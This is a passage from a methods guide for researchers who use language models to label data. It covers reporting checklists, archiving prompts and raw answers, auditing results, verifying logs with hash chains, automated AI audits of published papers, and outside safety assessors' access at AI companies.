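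A journal could close much of the gap by requiring an existing checklist, either GUIDE-LLM or the equivalent in its field, at submission and returning papers that don't give the exact model version, the full prompts and the treatment of unusable answers. An editorial assistant could check all three without knowing anything about language models.

### Objections to checklists

Experts in the Delphi study shared critics' concern that reporting checklists take too much time. Feuerriegel and colleagues respond that they cut their checklist from 29 items to 14 and that authors may refer to sections of the paper instead of repeating their content. If an agent writes too many prompts to list, authors can provide source code and configuration files instead.

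How much work the checklist takes depends mostly on when authors start it. GUIDE-LLM's website recommends completing it during the research. If the incivility team's script saves logs, the team can take most of its answers from them. Without logs, the team may be unable to recover the returned model name or the number of refusals a year later. Studies with several models take more work because GUIDE-LLM calls for separate answers for each model. For the twelve configurations, a spreadsheet with one row for each is easier to fill in and read than twelve forms.

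Overlapping checklists are a nuisance for research that crosses fields. A team that uses an LLM to label doctors' messages to patients might have to consider both TRIPOD-LLM and GUIDE-LLM, and an economics journal could add a third standard. But these standards cover largely the same facts, so the team can keep one complete record and copy from it into whichever form the journal requires. Journals could help by accepting a completed checklist from another field and asking only for the missing information.

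Another objection is that authors will tick boxes without becoming more transparent. Feuerriegel and colleagues reply that authors often omit even essential details, such as exact versions and prompts, so a short reminder is useful. The surveys above confirm that these details are missing, but they don't show that a checklist would help. A standard clearly isn't enough if nobody enforces it. In the review of cancer chatbots, the one study that cited TRIPOD-LLM was also the only one to report its system prompt, but it gave its prompts only in part. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often omitted details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code.

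A complete and honest checklist doesn't guarantee that a study is valid. GUIDE-LLM's item on human validation can be answered "yes", "no" or "N/A", and Feuerriegel and colleagues deliberately set no minimum level of validation, since full validation may be impractical in some studies and human labels can be biased too. Researchers can therefore complete every item even if nobody checked their labels. Reviewers have to judge the answers, and for a study like the incivility one, a "no" under validation is a good reason to ask for a hand-coded sample before accepting β.

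Reviewers can also check whether the checklist answers are true. If the paper reports five runs of 10,000 posts, the archive should contain at least 50,000 model answers or recorded refusals, with dates that match those in the paper. The prompt in the appendix should match the one in the script, and the returned model name should match the one in the methods section. If any of these checks fails, the reviewer has found a mistake that the checklist alone would not have shown.

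## Archiving a study and auditing it afterwards

A reviewer needs the files behind a disclosure to check it, and authors often keep too few of them. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Reconstructing the earlier steps, such as cleaning the data and excluding cases, was often harder than running the final analysis.

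In the incivility study, the file of labels is the final dataset and the model's answers are the raw data. The team should therefore archive all 50,000 answers from its five runs as well as the 10,000 labels.

### What to deposit

| File | Contents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Text, date and party, with the code that selected them | Whether the team left posts out |
| Requests | Every request exactly as the script sent it, with its settings | Whether the paper prints the prompt that the team used |
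| Raw answers | The full response, with time, returned model name, stop reason and token count | Whether the parser read the answers correctly |
| Refusals and errors | The same record for every blocked, truncated or repeated request | Whether unusable answers came mostly from one party |
| Human labels | Codebook, each coder's labels and each post's chance of selection | Whether the corrected β is right |
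| Code | Scripts for labelling, parsing and regression, with software versions | Whether the files lead to the published numbers |
| Prompt log | Discarded drafts and configurations, with their results | Whether the team chose a prompt for its β |
| Fine-tuned weights, if any | Weights, training examples and the exact base model | Whether the tuned model behaves as the paper reports |

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) shows how a study that used a closed model can be archived for later auditing. Its archive holds the prompts, the models' screening decisions and the analysis code, so readers can recompute every reported comparison. The paper states that a new run may give different output.

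Before depositing a package, authors should run all of it on a computer that has never held the project. Software can find many of the usual mistakes. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) presents a module that looks for missing files, file paths that exist only on the author's machine, and reported values that the code never computes. The module uses no AI and can run locally, so it also suits confidential packages. Authors also need to remove their API keys from the scripts, since anyone who finds a working key can spend the team's money.

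### Where to deposit it

Some platforms promise to preserve files, and others mainly help people share them. Vilhuber puts Zenodo and Dataverse in the first group. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, gives some models a permanent identifier (a DOI) but doesn't formally guarantee that the files will last. GitHub is convenient for writing code, but an owner can rewrite or delete a repository at any time.

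| Platform | Best use | Preservation | Typical size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | The finished archive | Formal commitment, with a DOI | 50 GB per record, more on request |
| Dataverse | The finished archive, including restricted files | Formal commitment, with a DOI | Often a few GB per file, depending on the university |
| Hugging Face | Model weights that others will run | No formal guarantee | Large enough for full model weights |
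| GitHub | Code still under development | No formal guarantee | 100 MB per ordinary file |

Platforms change these limits, so a team should check them before planning its archive. Most labelling studies will be small enough for any of the platforms. If each answer and its metadata take up two kilobytes, the incivility team's 50,000 answers come to 100 megabytes. The team can develop its code on GitHub, have Zenodo archive the final version, and cite Zenodo's identifier in the paper.

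Fine-tuned weights are harder to store because they often exceed the quotas of research repositories. Vilhuber thinks the tools for preserving anything above 200 gigabytes are underdeveloped. However, many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, which may take up less than a gigabyte. The team can deposit the adapter with a checksum of the base model. The adapter is usable only as long as someone has the base model, so the team should keep a copy if the license allows it.

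### When the files can't be public

Researchers sometimes have no right to publish the most complete archive of a study, or even to create it. For interviews, this depends first on whether the participants agreed to let a company process their words. If researchers promised in the consent form to keep transcripts "within the research team", they can't use a commercial API, even if the provider deletes the data the same day. For new studies, they should state in the form that a company will process the transcripts, how long it will keep them, and whether it may train on them. For old interviews, they can ask the participants or the ethics board for permission, or use an open-weight model on the university's own machine.

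Logs can identify people even after the researcher has removed their names. A model asked to summarize an interview may mention that the speaker is a mayor who lost a son in a particular flood. The summary, the model's written reasoning and any error message that repeats the request all need the same review as the transcript.

Fine-tuned weights can also leak their training text, though less visibly. If a team trains a model on patient letters, the model may memorize passages, and someone with the weights can try to extract them with suitable prompts. Even if the team tries this a few times and fails, someone else may succeed. Vilhuber therefore asks researchers to consider whether privacy allows them to release a tuned model.

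Copyright and contracts limit sharing even when nobody's privacy is at stake. A newspaper may let a team analyze its articles but not republish them, and social media platforms may forbid people to redistribute posts. Some AI providers restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. That restriction could conflict with a license that permits any reuse. Miller (2026), in *From Reproducibility to Responsibility*, argues that individual researchers can't be experts in all of this, and that universities should have lawyers work with librarians and have technology transfer offices work with ethics committees.

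| Obstacle | What to share instead | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Names and details in raw answers | Redacted logs, with the same code for the same person throughout | The chance to check whether redacted details affected the labels |
| Sensitive transcripts | Restricted access for researchers who apply | Speed, and sometimes access |
| Texts under copyright or platform terms | Identifiers or links, and the code to collect the texts again | Posts that their authors have since deleted |
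| A tuned model that may have memorized private text | Training code and test results, with the weights under restricted access | The ability to probe the model freely |
| Nothing real can leave the team | Synthetic examples that run through the same code | Any evidence about the real labels |

Synthetic examples need a warning in the README. If the incivility team deposits 50 invented posts, an auditor can use them to check that the parser handles refusals properly, but a β estimated from them is meaningless. Restricted access to the real posts is the better solution when the result is in dispute. The file descriptions, prompts and refusal counts can usually stay public.

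The archive's README, like the paper, should list the researchers' ties to providers, including free credits, paid work, early access to a model and any right of the provider to see the manuscript first. It should also mention any dependence on continued access, since a provider can withdraw it. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they help an auditor decide what to check first. If the provider gave the team credits and the team reports that the provider's model beat an open-weight one, the auditor should start with that comparison.

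### Four levels of audit

An auditor can do four things with a good archive, and each detects problems that the others miss.

| Level | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results from stored answers | Parser bugs, missing steps, dropped refusals, copying errors | Whether the model really gave these answers, and whether they are right |
| Rerun a sample on the same model | A wrong prompt or setting, a changed model, invented answers | Errors that the model makes every time |
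| Rerun on another model | A result that depends on the choice of model | Which model is right |
| Relabel a sample by hand | Wrong labels, and errors that favor one party | Flaws in the codebook's definition |

It makes sense to recompute results first, because this requires neither the model nor new coders. Missing material is usually the obstacle. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) used an AI workflow to recompute results from 92 political science studies and succeeded with 87%. The failures were caused by incomplete replication materials, not unstable computation. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026) describes a larger project in which researchers started with 600 social science papers but completed reproductions for only 143. Of those, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely.

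Suppose an auditor opens the incivility archive a year after publication. The paper reports 600 uncivil posts by party A and 500 by party B, out of 5,000 each, so β is 2.0 percentage points. The auditor runs the regression on the stored labels and also gets 2.0, but gets 1.5 after running the parser on the raw answers and repeating the regression with the resulting labels.

Half a point corresponds to 25 posts, which is few enough to read. The auditor compares the two sets of labels post by post and finds 35 differences, 30 from party A and five from party B. In every case the stored label is "uncivil", the parser's label is "civil", and the model had refused to label the post. According to the paper, human coders labelled the 62 posts that the model refused in every run. The archived parser records all refusals as "civil", so someone must have pasted in the coders' labels afterwards, from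 a file that is missing from the archive. The authors find the file, the auditor adds a line of code to merge it, and β returns to 2.0.

In this case, the published number was correct but the archive was incomplete. An auditor who had stopped at 1.5 would have wrongly reported an error in the paper. It is safer to work backwards from the result until two adjacent steps disagree, then read the cases that differ. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) automated a similar search. Their agents rebuilt published analyses from the original data and a description of the methods, without access to the papers, their code or their results. The system then compared the numbers cell by cell and traced each discrepancy to a cause. Some failures were the agents' mistakes, while others arose because papers described their methods too vaguely.

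The auditor now sends 500 random posts to the same model version, with the prompt from the paper's appendix. The new labels differ from those of the first stored run on 41 posts. The five stored runs normally disagree with each other on about 2% of posts, which would be ten out of 500, so chance can't explain 41. The auditor checks the possible causes in order of how easy they are to rule out:

1. The returned model name matches the stored one.
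2. The requests don't match. The stored requests include a rule about repeating another person's insult, which is missing from the appendix. The authors had printed an earlier draft.
3. With the stored request, 12 labels differ instead of 41, which is close to the usual variation.

If the requests had been identical, the auditor would have compared token counts, which reveal a changed reasoning setting, and stop reasons, which reveal a changed filter. If neither had shown a difference, the remaining explanations would have been that the provider had changed the model without renaming it or that the authors had altered their log. A rerun can't show which is correct. If the provider has retired the model, the auditor has to skip this level but can still carry out the other three.

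Next, the auditor labels all the posts with a newer open-weight model and gets a β of 0.9. This is within the range of 0.6 to 2.9 that the authors reported for their twelve configurations, so it adds little information. A value of −3 would have been concerning, but the auditor would have needed human labels to decide which model's labels to trust.

Finally, two new coders label 200 random posts without seeing any earlier label. They disagree with the stored labels on 12 posts, or 6%, which puts the error rate for the whole file between about 3% and 10%. That range is too wide to correct β. The coders' time may be better spent on the original 500 gold labels, because the corrected estimate depends on them. Coders won't agree on everything, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that even the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later. The auditor should therefore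 compare the new disagreement rate with the rate at which the original coders disagreed with each other.

An auditor with only an afternoon can recompute β and read 100 randomly chosen raw answers. If a problem affects 3% of the answers, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%.

### Showing that a log is genuine

Anyone can edit a text file, including a log of model answers. Vilhuber suggests making logs more credible with cryptographic hashes, which work like the checksums for model weights. For a long log, the script can chain them. It computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

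hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by recordᵢ)

Each logged answer gets a hash, computed from the answer and the previous hash with a function such as SHA-256. If someone later changes the 300th answer, its hash and all later hashes change. The authors could still recompute the chain after a change, so they need to give the last hash to an outsider, for example by posting it on a registration site on the day the run ends. A reader can then confirm that the log hasn't changed since that day.

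The hash doesn't prove that the author produced the log honestly. A dishonest author could invent the answers before computing the hash, or run the model ten times and register only the log with the best β. Registering the number of runs in advance and checking the provider's bill make the second trick harder. Hashes can also reveal private data. If a team publishes a separate hash for each short interview answer, an outsider can hash likely answers and look for a match. Adding a long random string to each answer before hashing prevents this if the team keeps the string secret.

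In the TRACE project's approach, which Vilhuber mentions as suited to certain circumstances, the computer system that runs an analysis issues a signed record of the inputs, outputs and running conditions. Readers then rely on a third party, the system's operator, rather than on the author alone. This suits the regression in the incivility study, or labelling on a university's own servers. With a closed model, the record can show what the script sent to the API and what came back, but not how the provider processed the request.

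Proving which model produced an answer is harder still. With open weights, the auditor can rerun the stored requests and compare the labels. A single matching label is weak evidence, because two good models might agree on 94% of posts. But at that rate, a substitute model would label about 600 of 10,000 posts differently, many more than rounding errors would change at temperature zero. If the archive includes label probabilities, a much smaller sample is enough.

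Outsiders need the provider's help to verify an answer from a closed model. The provider could digitally sign each answer, along with the request, the time and the model version. This would prove that the text came from the provider, but readers would still have to trust the provider about which weights had run. Ristea and Mavroudis propose secure hardware that signs a record of the configuration, which would reduce that dependence. Cryptographers have also designed proofs that a particular set of secret weights produced an answer, but generating such a proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer itself. For now, an archived model name such as "x-large-2026-01-15" records only what the provider reported.

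### Audits run by language models

Recomputing results is slow, repetitive work, so researchers have begun to hand it to LLMs. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest such project, which covered 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. The workflow reran the original calculations, compared the output with the published results and tested how sensitive the results were. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

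That is a count of flags, and a flag can come from a mistake in the article, an incomplete package or a misreading by the LLM. Neither the abstract nor the introduction gives a rate of false flags. Schwartz and colleagues describe the work as ongoing. They improve the workflow as they learn from individual cases and apply each improvement to all the packages. The computing is less complete for values in appendices than for values in the articles. The paper discloses on its first page that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

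Counting by article makes even a low rate of false flags look dramatic. Suppose an article reports 300 numbers, all of them correct, and a workflow wrongly flags one number in 200. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags the article at least once is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The match with the real figure is a coincidence and isn't evidence of this workflow's actual error rate, but it does show that the share of flagged articles can't be treated as the share of wrong articles. Experts could estimate the rate of false flags to within about seven percentage points by checking a random sample of 200 flags.

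Some of the project's findings are easier to trust because readers can check them without relying on the LLM's judgment. For example, in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A reader can check this by deleting that unit and rerunning the regression.

Other projects have filtered their flags differently. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* article on 100 papers that leading economics journals had recently accepted. The company Refine checked the papers with several AI models and had a person review the serious errors. The checks flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Most of the remaining issues were matters of interpretation or inconsistencies between text and tables.

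*Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined 138 papers. A third agent tried to refute each problem they claimed to find and discarded the ones it refuted. Of the 2,035 that remained, it graded 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. Trying to refute each claim is a good idea, but an AI did this step too, so a false claim can survive if all three agents misunderstand the same convention.

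An audit using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that human experts quickly recognized many of these as the AI's own errors. For example, one flagged paper had said that simulations matched observations. A computational astrophysicist judged this claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and thought the AI's "correct" version relied too heavily on a calibration that the field avoids. The experts checked only a few flags, from papers they knew, so their findings don't give an error rate for all 872.

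A journal needs to know both an automated auditor's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, and its recall, the share of real errors that it flags. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark for both in *Verifying the Verifiers*, with an expert judging flags for the precision test. On papers with a single known error, recall rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026, but it fell when a paper contained several errors. The auditors' confidence ratings were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error in its codebook, which is not exhaustive.

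Problems can also remain unfixed after an AI auditor finds them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to re-estimate published finance results and other agents to audit their work. The auditors found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, and the pipeline could not proceed until the agents had fixed them. After the last round, 108 serious findings, 14 of which could change an estimate, remained open across 69 papers. For 271 papers, the new estimate didn't match the published one. The auditors found more than minor errors in the agents' work on only 24 of these, so most of the mismatches either had another cause or came from errors the auditors missed.

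People still improve an AI audit, though perhaps by less each year. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams assessed the reproducibility of social science papers. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it. The experiment used ChatGPT and predates the strongest current models.

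An LLM audit is itself a study that uses an LLM, so it needs the same archive: model version, prompts, raw answers and discarded runs. The auditing model may have seen the original paper in its training data, which *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* gives as a possible reason for inflated success rates. Kohler and colleagues withhold the results from the agent, which keeps it from copying them but can't remove what the model has memorized. The assessment paper also warns that authors may start to optimize their packages for the automated check instead of improving the analysis.

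A journal that wants to use an AI auditor could begin with ordinary software like Metacheck, which gives the same result every time, and then use the model to look for problems the software doesn't catch. Each flag should come with a short script or a quotation so that a person can confirm it without repeating the audit. The editors could plant known errors in some packages to measure recall, have specialists check a random sample of flags to measure precision, and let authors reply before anyone publishes a list. People would then make the final check by sampling, much as they do for the labels in the incivility study.

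### Outsiders with privileged access

Researchers cannot archive what they never had, such as the provider's system prompt, filters and training data. A few outside organizations have recently gained access to parts of this at two leading companies to assess safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to employees'. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors.

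The terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* publicly describe the terms of each pilot.

| Assessor | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to employees' | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
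| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests and transcripts | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and the final report will list the requests it declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. These arrangements let readers judge how much OpenAI shaped the assessment, even when they can't see the evidence.

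Critics consider the access too narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

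Companies also want time to fix problems before the public hears of them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this in the seven principles for assessors it published in September. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It is a drawback for research on how a model behaves, because the company may have replaced the version studied by the time the report appears.

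Privileged access is like the secure rooms where economists use confidential data, except that no second team has a right to repeat the work. In OpenAI's pilot, the company approves the assessors and the scope of their work. The assessors work on safety, so nobody in these programs will check, for example, whether a filter treated two parties' posts differently in March.

They could still help ordinary researchers by answering narrower questions. An assessor with access to the provider's records could check whether a dated model version ran with the same weights, system prompt and filters from March to June, or search the training data for a particular set of gold labels. The provider would not have to publish its secrets. The incivility team could then replace two entries of "not disclosed by the provider" with the assessor's findings.
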